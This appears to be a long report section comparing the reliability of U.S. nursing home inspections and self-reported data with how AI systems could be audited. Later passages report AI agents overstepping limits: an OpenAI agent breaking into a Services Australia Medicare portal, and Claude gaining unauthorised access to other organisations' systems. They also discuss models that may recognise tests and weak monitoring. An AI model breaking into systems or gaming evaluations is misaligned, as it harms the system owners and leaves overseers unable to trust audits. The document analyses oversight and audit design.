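In most other federal checks, officials accompany the state team and watch it work. GAO points out that inspectors may be more careful when watched, just as nursing home staff are. In a third of homes, the state's ordinary inspections recorded on average 83% fewer serious deficiencies than inspections with federal observers. GAO calculated that figure only for homes where the observed inspections found more, so chance accounts for some of the gap.

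### Two teams in the same building

In *Reliability of the Nursing Home Survey Process*, Lee, Gajewski and Thompson (2006) removed the delay between visits by having two teams, one from the local region and one from outside it, inspect Kansas nursing homes together. Both teams had the same information at the same time, so any disagreement came from how they interpreted it.

The teams mostly agreed on how many deficiencies a home had. Lee and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when both teams always give the same count and near 0 when their counts for the same home are no more alike than counts for different homes. The correlation was 0.87 for all deficiencies and 0.76 for serious ones. But the teams often disagreed about a deficiency's scope and severity, or about which rule the home had broken.

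Two inspection teams can report the same number of deficiencies at a home without finding the same problems. One might cite five problems in the kitchen and the other five problems with medicines. Lee and colleagues conclude that inspections are reliable for totals but only moderately reliable for individual citations. Someone comparing homes by their totals can therefore trust the results more than a home facing a penalty over a single G-level citation can.

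The study covered one state, so it cannot explain the gap between California and Connecticut. It also gives an optimistic picture of agreement, because each team might have missed some of the evidence if it had worked alone.

The HHS Office of Inspector General found similar disagreements when it read 310 inspection reports from six states. Two teams in the same state found unlocked closets containing dangerous cleaning chemicals. One team cited inadequate supervision and the other cited an accident hazard. In 26 reports, inspectors cited homes under the rule on residents' dignity for 17 kinds of problem, including a full bedpan, disrespectful language and slow service at meals.

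It is easy to overestimate agreement on individual items, because most items on an inspector's list are fine and both inspectors will pass them. Suppose two inspectors each check 100 items:

| | Second inspector cites it | Second inspector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| First inspector cites it | 10 | 10 |
| First inspector passes it | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 items, which sounds good. But each cites 20% of the items, so if they had chosen at random they would both have cited 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and both passed 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the inspectors achieved:

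κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

On the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, these inspectors score little more than a third. When one of them cites an item, the other has passed it half the time.

### Estimating what both inspectors missed

We can also use two sets of findings to estimate how many problems neither inspector found. Biologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

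Suppose one inspector finds 12 problems in a home, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The first inspector found six of the second's 10 problems, which suggests that the first inspector finds about 60% of all the problems in the home. If 12 problems are 60% of the total, there are about 20 (12 × 10 / 6). Together the inspectors found 16 different problems, so about four remain undiscovered.

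This calculation assumes that the inspectors worked independently, that nothing changed between their visits, that every problem they recorded was real, and that the matches between their two lists are correct. It also assumes that all problems are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Small numbers also make the estimate unstable. It would be 24 with five shared problems instead of six, and 17 with seven.

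The estimate is usually too low when some problems are easier to find than others. Suppose a home has 10 obvious problems, each of which an inspector has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 subtle ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each inspector would find 11 problems and about eight would be found by both, giving an estimate of 15 when the real number is 30. It is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum, provided the inspectors' findings are genuine.

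### Why inspectors leave problems out

The most detailed evidence on causes is in GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2009), which includes questionnaire responses from 2,340 inspectors and the heads of 50 state agencies. Pennsylvania's inspectors are absent because a senior state official told them not to respond.

Among the agency heads, 44% said that confusion about the definition of actual harm at least sometimes led to understatement. CMS's definition excluded failures with only "limited consequence to the resident", and one agency head did not know whether this exclusion applied to a resident who became dehydrated but recovered in hospital. An inspector who thinks it does will rate the failure D where a colleague who disagrees would rate it G.

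Inexperience was another common cause. GAO compared the nine states where comparative inspections had most often found serious misses with the 10 where they had found the fewest.

| | Fewest serious misses | Most serious misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vacant inspector posts | 12% | 24% |
| Inspectors with less than two years' experience | 25% | 38% |
| Inspectors who said initial training had not prepared them to grade deficiencies | 16% | 29% |
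| Teams that federal observers rated below satisfactory at deciding on deficiencies | 4% | 17% |

Some states ended up in the wrong column by chance, since many had few comparative inspections. But random errors like these would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, and all four measures differ in the same direction.

Nursing homes add to the shortage by hiring inspectors away from state agencies. The head of Virginia's agency told GAO that homes value people who have passed the federal inspectors' test and recruit them once the state has trained them. AI companies could easily hire staff away from an audit firm or a regulator in the same way.

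States still staff their inspections very differently. Skinner and Stevenson (2025), in *Nursing Home Surveyor and Survey Team Characteristics Across States*, found that 72% of Michigan's inspectors in 2023 had at least four years' experience inspecting nursing homes, compared with 18% of Kentucky's. Registered nurses made 94% of inspectors' visits in Louisiana but 18% in Colorado and South Carolina. Routine inspection teams averaged two inspectors in Kansas and 4.6 in Connecticut. Skinner and Stevenson caution that these figures do not measure how strict a state is, and they leave the link between staffing and inspection quality to future research.

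Inspectors who are unsure or short of time have a reason to leave a problem out. They have to defend a citation to a supervisor, and then perhaps to the home, but usually nobody asks them to defend an omission. This may be why inexperienced inspectors record too few deficiencies rather than too many.

Supervisors strengthen this bias when they check only whether the evidence supports each citation. More than half of inspectors told GAO that supervisors at least sometimes removed deficiencies (54%) or changed their grades (53%). Some of these changes were surely right, though GAO could not tell how many. But in 26 states, nobody from the agency's central office reviewed inspections with deficiencies graded D to F, the ones most likely to deserve a higher grade. In the earlier study by the HHS Office of Inspector General, states with the fewest deficiencies per home removed an average of 7.4%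 of deficiencies from draft reports, about twice the share in other states.

Homes can then dispute the remaining deficiencies. In fiscal year 2007, states deleted 20% of disputed deficiencies and downgraded another 7%. A home has no reason to argue that a deficiency was more serious than the inspectors rated it, so disputes can correct overstatement but not understatement. Only 16% of inspectors thought their state's dispute process favoured the homes, but in four states more than 40% did.

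Pressure can also come from outside the agency. The heads of 12 state agencies reported pressure from homes, the industry or legislators, and seven said it at least sometimes led to understatement. In one state, officials said industry groups had threatened to block the confirmation of the agency's head if serious citations increased. The same state abandoned an inspection because of pressure from a home, and a federal team that completed it six weeks later found many of the same problems. GAO describes such cases as isolated, though agency heads may be reluctant to admit to them. About 20% of inspectors said their agency had a practice of not citing some deficiencies, but only four agency heads said so.

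Harsher penalties may make inspectors more reluctant to give serious grades. In January 2000, CMS began requiring immediate penalties for homes that harmed residents in two successive inspections. G grades fell from about 10,000 in 1999 to 7,700 in 2000. Care may have improved, but GAO suggests that some states avoided giving grades that would trigger a penalty. A serious grade also means more work for the agency, which has to return to the home. In all, 16% of inspectors said workload influenced what they cited.

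An AI auditor hired by the company it audits would face most of these pressures, plus the risk of losing a client. A reviewer at the audit firm may question a harsh finding because the client will object to it, but the client will not complain about a fault the auditor missed.

### Detailed rules and broad standards

Writing more precise rules may not reduce disagreement among inspectors. In *The Politics of Legalism*, a study of nursing home regulation, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) found that regulators do not necessarily enforce precise rules more consistently than vague standards. They describe a "reliability paradox", in which making one part of the law more reliable can make the law as a whole less reliable.

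American inspections show how this could happen. Inspectors have about 200 standards to apply, and by 2009 the guidance for two of them was more than 50 pages long. An inspector who follows one long set of instructions carefully has less time for everything else. Many narrow rules also give inspectors more ways to disagree. The teams that found unlocked chemicals agreed about the danger and would have recorded the same deficiency if a single rule had covered accidents.

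Precise guidance can still help with a single standard. CMS rewrote its guidance on pressure sores in 2004, and four years later only 5% of inspectors told GAO that it was not good enough to identify deficiencies. 21% said the same of the guidance on pain management, which CMS had not yet revised. These figures measure inspectors' opinions of the guidance, not whether they agreed with each other more often when using it.

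Making inspections more consistent may not make them more accurate, because two inspectors who follow the same checklist will both overlook a problem that is not on it. CMS developed a structured method in which software guided inspectors through larger samples of residents and standard interview questions. All eight agency heads who had started using it expected more consistent results. An independent evaluation in 2007 found that inspectors using the method recorded more deficiencies, but it found no improvement in accuracy.

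A nursing home may not know what a broad standard requires, and it can more easily dispute a finding based on one. The FRONTIER Act's test of whether safeguards are "adequate" has this problem. California could test a draft of its criteria for verification organisations by asking two teams to apply it to the same system. If the teams reached different conclusions, the state could find out whether they disagreed about the facts, the seriousness of a fault or the meaning of a rule. It would need to rewrite the criteria only if they disagreed about the meaning of a rule.

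### Repeating AI audits

Like nursing home inspectors, AI auditors can disagree whenever a finding depends on judgement. But their work is easier to compare, because a deployer's logs let a second auditor examine exactly what the first one saw. When CMS sends a second team to a nursing home, the home may have changed since the first visit, so a fault that only the second team reports may be new. However, reviewing the same cases only tests the auditors' judgement. To check whether the first auditor looked in the right places, a regulator would also need a second auditor to choose its own cases and interview staff.

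High agreement can be especially misleading when faults are rare. Suppose two auditors read 1,000 conversations and each flags 20, with 10 on both lists. They agree on 98% of the conversations, but each passed half of what the other flagged, and kappa is 0.49. An audit scheme should therefore publish the number of shared and unshared findings rather than the percentage agreement.

Repeating part of an audit can take little extra time. Suppose an auditor reads 400 logged cases for each client and spends 15 minutes on each case, or 100 hours per client. Repeating all of them would double the reading time, while repeating 20 would add five hours, or 5%. A regulator could learn little about any one audit from 20 cases, but if the auditor had 20 clients, the regulator could combine the repeated cases to get 400.

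Kappa is imprecise in small samples. If the auditors agreed as often as the inspectors in the 100-item example, 100 repeated cases would give a 95% range for kappa of roughly 0.15 to 0.60, which could mean very poor or fairly good agreement. With 400 cases, the range would narrow to between 0.26 and 0.49, assuming that cases from the same client are no more alike than others. An auditor of frontier developers may have only two or three clients, so a regulator would have to repeat a much larger part of each audit to collect enough cases.

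The regulator should choose at least some of the repeated cases at random. CMS picks homes for particular reasons, which may catch more bad inspections but left GAO unable to estimate how often state inspectors miss serious problems. The regulator could use half of its repeat checks on auditors it suspects and assign the rest at random. Official oversight of AI rules may need repeat checks too. New York City's enforcement of its law on hiring software has already been re-checked, as a later section describes.

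Auditors can agree and still be wrong, particularly when software does the checking. Two audit firms that use the same AI model to grade answers may agree almost perfectly because they make the same mistakes. When both firms miss the same faults, whether because of a shared grading model or evaluation awareness, the estimate of undiscovered problems will be too low.

A regulator could measure an AI auditor's accuracy by planting known faults in a copy of the system, such as a disabled filter or a wrong alarm threshold, and counting how many the auditor finds. Regulators can't test nursing home inspectors this way, because someone would have to neglect a resident on purpose. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the score would probably overstate the auditor's accuracy, but a low score would still be a clear warning that the auditor misses real faults.

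Auditors should also keep their draft findings. If a supervisor or client persuades an auditor to drop or soften a finding, a second team that sees only the final report cannot tell whether the auditor missed the problem or was talked out of reporting it fully. More training might help auditors who miss problems, but it would not reduce pressure from a client. A dated record of each change, showing who made it and why, would let a regulator tell the difference.

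## What ratings and self-reported figures say about outcomes

Inspectors see homes on their better days, miss some deficiencies and grade others inconsistently. Their ratings could still be useful if homes that score well help residents live longer. This is hard to check because healthier people, who would live longer anywhere, may choose better-rated homes.

### Using distance to test inspection ratings

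Like Gandhi and colleagues, Chen and Dillender avoided this problem by looking at where people lived before they entered a home. They used inspection scores from 2014 to 2019 to split each state's homes into a better-rated half and a worse-rated half. For each patient, they calculated how much farther it was to the nearest better-rated home than to the nearest worse-rated one. Of two equally ill people in the same county, the one who lives closer to a better-rated home is more likely to enter one.

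Suppose two equally healthy groups of people enter nursing homes, and 70% of the first group choose a better-rated home, compared with 50% of the second, because the first group lives closer to one. If 15.32% of the first group and 15.48% of the second die within 90 days, the death rates differ by 0.16 percentage points. Distance changed the choice of only one person in five, so the difference in death rates between better-rated and other homes must be five times as large, or 0.8 points.

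Those numbers are invented, except for the result. Chen and Dillender studied 5.6 million people aged 66 to 100 who were entering a nursing home for the first time. They estimate that 90-day mortality was 0.8 percentage points lower in better-rated homes, or 5.2% below the average. The gap grew over the first six months and then held steady for the rest of the year, so the better-rated homes did more than delay deaths by a few weeks.

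The method would fail if people who lived near better-rated homes were healthier to begin with. Chen and Dillender predicted each person's risk of death from age, sex, 27 chronic conditions and other characteristics, and found that the predicted risk hardly varied with distance from those homes. Their result held when they left out stays within two weeks of an inspection, so the extra staff on inspection days cannot explain it. Neighbourhoods near well-rated homes may still have better hospitals, which data on the patients would not necessarily reveal.

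The study doesn't show that a good rating causes better survival, since a competent manager might produce both. This doesn't matter to a family choosing a home, because a good rating is associated with better survival either way.

### Ranking homes and certifying them

Ratings explain 10.3% of the variance in homes' effects on mortality, which is a correlation of about 0.32. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the better-rated of two randomly chosen homes would also be the better one for survival about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the unexplained variation is expected, because inspectors also check things like privacy and meal quality, which matter to residents but rarely determine who survives.

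Chen and Dillender note, however, that Olenski and Sacher (2024) found almost no correlation between homes' inspection stars and their effects on survival. Those stars reflect both routine inspections and complaint investigations, which depend on who complains and about what. Chen and Dillender used only routine inspections. This difference could explain the conflicting results, at least in part.

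Ratings were also less informative about the quarter of homes that increased staffing most for inspectors, where the link between rating and mortality was weaker and not statistically significant. An AI auditor could likewise put less trust in the score of a deployer whose records show a jump in overrides during the audit.

A rating can put homes in the right order and still overstate how good each one is. For example, three homes might normally provide 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6 hours of care per resident per day, when the regulator requires 3.5. If each adds 6% while inspectors are present, roughly the increase Chen and Dillender measured, the inspectors see about 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8. The order is still correct, but the middle home passes a standard it fails for the rest of the year.

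CMS is now using ratings in a way that blurs this distinction. It plans to put a gold trophy on the Care Compare pages of the homes it selects for lighter inspections. The Long Term Care Community Coalition (2026), which campaigns for residents, calls the trophies "dangerously misleading" and argues that past results don't reliably indicate quality. Chen and Dillender's results contradict the broadest version of that argument, because better-rated homes had lower mortality on average. But the coalition has a point about the trophies, because a family will probably read one as a promise about a particular home, and a correlation of 0.32 is too weak to support that.

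Buyers of AI systems could make the same mistake. Suppose an auditor tests five systems that flag likely heart attacks in emergency patients, and the best one misses 6% of heart attacks. A hospital that has to buy one of the five should choose that one. But the test doesn't establish that a 6% miss rate is acceptable, or that the rate would be the same in the hospital's own emergency department, with different patients and tired staff.

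Researchers could test the validity of AI ratings more directly than they can test nursing home ratings. They cannot randomly assign people to nursing homes, but a hospital that considered two AI systems acceptable could randomly assign patients to one or the other and count the missed diagnoses. If systems with better audit scores did not miss fewer diagnoses, the regulator would need to change the audit.

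### What goes into the Five-Star rating

Most families see the Five-Star rating rather than the inspection score. The rating has three parts, and homes supply much of the data for two of them.

| Part | Source of the data | Who produces the data |
|---|---|---|
| Health inspections | Routine inspections and complaint investigations | State inspectors |
| Staffing | Payroll records | The home |
| Quality measures | Assessments of residents | The home |
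| | Medicare billing records | Hospitals and others that bill Medicare |

Under the rules that Chen and Dillender describe, a nursing home's overall rating starts from its inspection rating. Staffing and quality measures change the overall rating only if they are very high or very low. A home with one star for inspections can get no more than two stars overall, however good its other figures are.

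The cap stops homes with the worst inspection results from getting a high rating through self-reported figures. A home with average inspection results isn't capped, so it can still raise its rating by reporting excellent figures. Chen and Dillender also cite research by Lu (2012) indicating that homes can improve the aspects of care that others scrutinise while neglecting those that go unreported.

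### The falls that homes did not report

Nursing homes must regularly assess each resident on a standard federal form, the Minimum Data Set. One item records whether the resident has had a fall that caused a major injury. CMS uses the answers to calculate the fall rates on Care Compare, so a home that leaves out a fall looks safer.

When a nursing home resident goes to hospital with a broken hip, the hospital bills Medicare, which creates a record separate from the home's own. The hospital needs an accurate bill to get paid and usually has no stake in the home's fall rate. The federal health department's inspector general searched these bills for residents who had suffered major injuries in falls, then checked whether the homes had recorded the falls.

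Nursing homes did not report 43% of residents' falls with major injury, according to HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (September 2025). The Long Term Care Community Coalition's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025) puts the count at nearly 18,400 of 42,000 falls between July 2022 and June 2023. The unreported share ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. For-profit homes, large homes and homes belonging to chains failed to report most often.

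Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report falls that appeared in hospital bills. This is partly because every unreported fall lowers a home's published rate. A family looking for the safest home could therefore choose one of the least honest or least careful at reporting falls. Suppose two homes each have 100 residents. One has four serious falls and reports them all, while the other has six and reports two. Care Compare would show rates of 4% and 2%, so the home with more falls would appear to have half the fall rate.

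Self-reports can therefore fail in a way that inspection ratings, on average, do not. They can put the worse home first.

Hospital bills have limits too. They don't include injuries that the home treated itself, and HHS OIG examined only people enrolled in Medicare. The bills also don't show why a fall is missing. Some homes may have hidden falls on purpose and others may just have filled in the form badly, but the published rate is wrong in both cases.

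Home health agencies also underreport falls. HHS OIG (2026) says in a presentation that it checked these agencies against hospital bills in 2023 and found they had failed to report 55% of major-injury falls accurately. For-profit agencies did worse, as for-profit nursing homes did, according to AGG's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, a law firm's summary.

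CMS agreed that it should make the fall data complete and accurate and consider similar improvements for other measures. HHS OIG still lists both recommendations as unimplemented, with an update due on 29 January 2027. CMS does audit payroll data, and a home that submits false hours gets the lowest rating for staffing. A penalty like this gives homes a reason to report honestly only if someone is likely to notice false figures.

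### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI developers also report on their own safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. The report lists several limitations, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger.

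METR, one of the two organisations that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's training and safeguards. Similarly, a nursing home might have few falls because most of its residents cannot get out of bed. The low number would be accurate, but a family could learn little from it about how well the staff prevent falls, and it could rise quickly if the home admitted more mobile residents. AI models are becoming more capable, so the risk from them could rise too.

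Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This second criticism is more serious, because a reassuring report is weak evidence of low risk if a high-risk company would probably have published one too. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that a low-risk company would publish a reassuring report 95% of the time. If a high-risk company would publish one 80% of the time, because its methods usually miss the problem, reading the report should lower the reader's estimate only to about 8.6%. If the methods missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 1.2%.

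METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which is like checking a nursing home's fall rate by reading the home's own paperwork. Even so, the internal version contained examples, missing from the public one, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and its comments led only to small changes.

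METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic gave METR much better access, including extensive internal data, but the public saw less of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

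The public could read the whole October review, but the reviewers had seen little. The November review drew on far more evidence, though the public had to take much of it on trust. Nursing home inspectors rarely have to choose between seeing evidence and publishing it, because a home has few secrets that would help a competitor. An AI audit scheme could reduce the problem by letting a second team with the same access read the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agrees.

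Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" claims about misalignment. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests just mean that training taught the model to pass them. Doctors, by contrast, can agree on whether a hip is broken. Cotra's objection is a good reason not to treat METR's agreement as a safety certificate, but it applies less to narrower claims, such as whether an AI agent broke into a computer system and when the company told the owner.

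### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was running internally without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent retrieved public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

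Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and texts that a minister released to parliament in November.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for reporting security flaws | 83 |
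| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |

Most of the delay came before OpenAI identified the incident, but the company then waited about four more weeks to tell the agency. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports that Anthony Albanese also called the use of a public mailbox "unacceptable". The government was slow as well, with nine days passing between the email and the prime minister's office hearing about it.

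OpenAI found the incident in a search that covered billions of agent runs. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report. An audit scheme that marked developers down for each incident they disclosed would reward those that searched least, just as Care Compare favours homes that don't report falls. A better scheme would give developers credit for searching thoroughly and telling the people affected quickly. It would also penalise them much more for incidents that an outsider discovers first than for those they report themselves.

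Even a company that searches for incidents can miss some. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of its models' work during security tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering material to share with METR, staff then came across records the scan had missed and found a fourth case. Anthropic next searched about 481 million records, using an automated filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious.

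The bigger search is reassuring, but it still depended on Anthropic's own records, filter and model. Claude could not review any case the filter missed. Preparing for an outside review exposed the gap in the first scan, which is a small piece of evidence that outsiders can improve self-reports before they check anything.

### Which records could play the part of hospital bills

Hospital bills exposed the missing falls because someone other than the home wrote them and had a separate reason to be accurate, and because the inspector general had legal access to them and could match each one to a particular resident and date. Records from other organisations could serve the same purpose for some AI systems.

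| What the company reports | Independent record | What the record would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by its AI agents | Logs kept by the owners of the systems attacked | Break-ins that left no trace or that nobody looked for |
| How many agent or training runs it carried out | Bills from the cloud provider | What the AI did during each run |
| Crashes involving its driverless taxis | Police reports and insurance claims | Minor crashes and near misses |
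| Heart attacks that a hospital's AI failed to flag | Later diagnoses and bills from other hospitals | Patients who never sought further treatment |
| Harmful advice from its chatbot | Complaints to regulators or consumer groups | Most cases, because few people complain |

The first row fits the Australian case. An intruder often leaves traces on the server it enters, so the portal's logs may have contained evidence of the breach in June. But Services Australia began checking only after OpenAI's email. Medicare's hospital bills were also useful only once someone compared them with the homes' reports. A regulator would need access to the independent records and staff assigned to make such comparisons regularly.

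An auditor could use cloud bills to check whether a developer had handed over all its logs. If the developer had paid for a million hours of computing and its logs covered only 800,000, the auditor would know to ask about the rest. This wouldn't work for a developer that owns its data centres, although electricity bills might give a rough check.

Matching would be the hardest step in many cases. Medicare can link a hospital bill to a nursing home resident because the billing and nursing home records identify the same person. A police report may not include which software version was driving the car, and a patient sent home by mistake may go to a hospital that doesn't know about the AI system. Deployers could make matching easier by recording a reference number for each AI-assisted decision in the patient's or customer's file.

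Chatbots are the hardest case. A person who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may end up in hospital, but the hospital has no reason to ask where the advice came from, and its bill will not mention the chatbot. Auditors would have to rely on sampled conversations, which the company stores. They could at least check whether the sample is complete by holding conversations from their own test accounts on known dates and looking for each one in the company's logs.

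## Staffing records as a daily measure of quality

Payroll records are easier to trust than most of what a nursing home reports about itself. Falsifying them takes much more effort than leaving a fall off a form. Staff notice when their pay is short, and a home that claims hours nobody worked must either pay for them or send the government figures that don't match its own books.

Nursing hours are also closely tied to care, because residents who cannot eat, wash or turn over in bed alone depend on a staff member being free to help. Homes record these hours every day, so a cut in staffing can show up long before the next inspection. The usual measure is hours of nursing per resident per day, including the work of nurse assistants. If nurses and assistants work a total of 250 hours in a day at a home with 71 residents, the average is about 3.5 hours. That may be enough where most residents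 can walk but too little where most need feeding, so CMS adjusts its staffing ratings for residents' needs.

### From a yearly form to daily payroll

Until 2018, CMS relied on staffing figures that homes reported about once a year, covering the two weeks before an inspection, according to HHS OIG's *CMS Use of Data on Nursing Home Staffing* (2021). Homes bring in extra staff around inspections, so even accurate figures could overstate normal staffing. Claims Journal's *Nursing Home Risks Heightened by Staffing Fluctuations* (2019) reports that the payroll data that replaced these figures showed lower staffing levels and a large weekend drop in every nursing job.

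The Affordable Care Act of 2010 is the legal basis for the Payroll-Based Journal. CMS's *Staffing Data Submission Payroll Based Journal (PBJ)* explains that the act requires homes to report hours from payroll and other records that an auditor can check, which they have had to do since November 2016. Every quarter, homes submit each worker's daily hours, including those of agency staff. An identification number lets CMS follow a worker within one home but not between homes. CMS's *Payroll-Based Journal Public Use Files* (2023) combine the hours with a daily count of residents, so anyone can look up how many nurses a home had on a particular Sunday.

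### Errors in the hours

CMS leaves out implausible figures, such as a quarterly average below 1.5 or above 12 nursing hours per resident per day. It also pays auditors to compare nurses' reported hours with payment records. Between April 2018 and March 2019, they audited an average of 390 homes a quarter, equivalent to about one home in ten over the year. A home failed if its figures were wrong by 4% or more, a threshold CMS later lowered to 3.59%. Between 10% and 19% of audited homes failed for this reason each quarter.

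Meal breaks were the most common problem, with errors at 78% of the homes that failed. A home that forgets to subtract a half-hour break from an eight-hour shift reports 8 hours instead of 7.5, which is almost 7% too many, so it could fail without trying to deceive anyone.

In 2021, HHS OIG called CMS's checks on nurse staffing "robust" without having verified the hours itself. It later verified them and reached a very different conclusion in its June 2026 report, *CMS’s Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information*. Auditors examined 100 samples of registered nurses' hours from March 2024 and found unsupported hours in 45. They estimated that about 5% of the hours reported that month lacked proper support, affecting 42% of the nurses. The errors were mostly modest, averaging about 18 hours per affected nurse over the month.

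According to LeadingAge, some homes mistakenly reported hours that nobody had worked, while others left out hours they had paid for. Some wrongly counted training, or work by nurses without the proper licence.

A 5% error matters less when researchers compare the same home's staffing on different days. If a home makes the same meal-break mistake every day, its recorded staffing level is wrong but the change from one day to the next is roughly right, so the data can still reveal extra staff on inspection days. The same error could change the result when a regulator checks whether a home meets a fixed minimum.

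CMS gives a nursing home one star for staffing if it fails an audit, submits no nurse data, or reports at least four days in a quarter without a registered nurse. The number of homes reporting four or more such days fell from 1,491 to 845 between the second quarter of 2018 and the first quarter of 2019. Some of the decrease may reflect better reporting rather than more nurses, since CMS said its policy encouraged homes to submit complete data.

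A family looking at a single star therefore cannot tell whether a home has too few nurses or poor records. ACHCA (2026), an association of nursing home administrators, describes a lawsuit by Our Lady's Center, a New Jersey home that expects the penalty for its staffing data to cost it $450,000 a year in Medicaid revenue. The home argues that CMS may be allowed to audit the data but has no authority to lower star ratings over errors, especially without offering an appeal.

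### Turnover that the figures leave out

Two homes can report the same hours even if one keeps its assistants for years and the other replaces them every month. CMS added staff turnover to its ratings in July 2022, but it counts only workers who complete at least 120 hours in their first 90 days, or about nine hours a week. CMS meant this rule to exclude people who cover an occasional shift, but it also excludes an assistant who works full time for two weeks and then quits.

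In *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, Petterson, Winter and colleagues (2026) recalculated turnover with every new hire included. By 2022–2023, CMS's rule left out 45% of new hires, and counting them raised the turnover rate for nursing staff by about 19 percentage points. When the researchers sorted homes into ten equal groups by turnover, only 30% of homes fell in the same group under both methods.

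The fuller measure shows more accurately how often staff leave, but it was no better as a guide to the quality of care. Both versions had similar, modest links with ten quality measures, including pressure ulcers and hospital visits.

### Homes with fewer staff have more serious deficiencies

KFF compared deficiencies at homes with low and high staffing in 2026.

| Share of homes with a deficiency involving | Low staffing | High staffing |
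|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | 32% | 18% |
| Immediate jeopardy | 27% | 10% |
| A pattern of failures | 82% | 65% |
| A widespread failure | 67% | 38% |

These differences are large, but they do not show that hiring more staff would remove them. A home with too little money may cut equipment and training as well as staff. Inspectors may also look harder at homes they know to be short of nurses. But homes with sicker residents may hire more people, which would make staffing look less helpful than it is.

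The same caution applies to a finding the Long Term Care Community Coalition reported in May 2026. Hospital stays were 3.5% longer in areas where nursing homes provided one hour less of nursing per patient per day. Hospitals there may have struggled to find places for patients who were ready to leave, but these areas may also differ in other ways.

### Evidence that staffing affects survival

Researchers try to separate cause from association by looking for events that change staffing for reasons unrelated to how well a home is run. In 1994, Denmark began offering parents up to a year of leave for each child under nine. More than 97% of Danish nurses were women, and many took the leave. Nursing homes could hire new assistants but not enough licensed nurses. *The Returns to Nursing* (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2021) found that the number of nurses in nursing homes fell by 10% and that deaths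 among residents rose considerably.

Leave depended on the ages of nurses' children, so some counties lost more nurses than others for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their homes. According to Eurasia Review's *Generous Parental Leave Leads To Staff Shortages, Nursing Home Deaths*, the study's estimates suggest that employing 1% fewer nurses raises one-year mortality among residents aged 85 and over by 1.9%. If the effect is proportional, losing 10% of nurses would raise mortality by about 19%. An earlier version, Friedrich and Hackmann's 2017 working paper, estimated a 13% increase after nurse employment fell 12% across hospitals and nursing homes. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both versions found that it was large.

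The working paper also gives a plausible explanation. Doctors are rarely present in nursing homes, so nurses have to notice when a resident needs to go to hospital. After the shortage began, fewer of the sickest residents went, and more died of heart and lung conditions that a hospital could have treated. Hospitals lost nurses too, but their death rates did not rise, perhaps because doctors there diagnose the most complicated cases themselves.

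Higher pay can improve care without adding staff hours. Ruffini (2020), in *Worker earnings, service quality, and firm profitability*, compared American nursing homes in neighbouring counties with different minimum wages between 1991 and 2017. A 10% higher minimum wage raised nursing assistants' earnings by 1.2% to 2.0%. Deaths in nursing homes fell by 3.1% to 3.3%, moderate and severe pressure ulcers by 1.7%, and inspection violations by 1% to 2%.

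The improvement probably came from assistants staying longer and working better, since homes did not hire more staff or replace assistants with nurses. Homes also took in more privately paying residents, who may have been healthier, but Ruffini found that changes in residents' recorded characteristics did not explain most of the improvement. The result may depend on how homes can pay for higher wages. Ruffini cites a British study by Giupponi and Machin (2018) in which violations increased after a minimum wage rise, and notes that British homes had less freedom to raise their prices.

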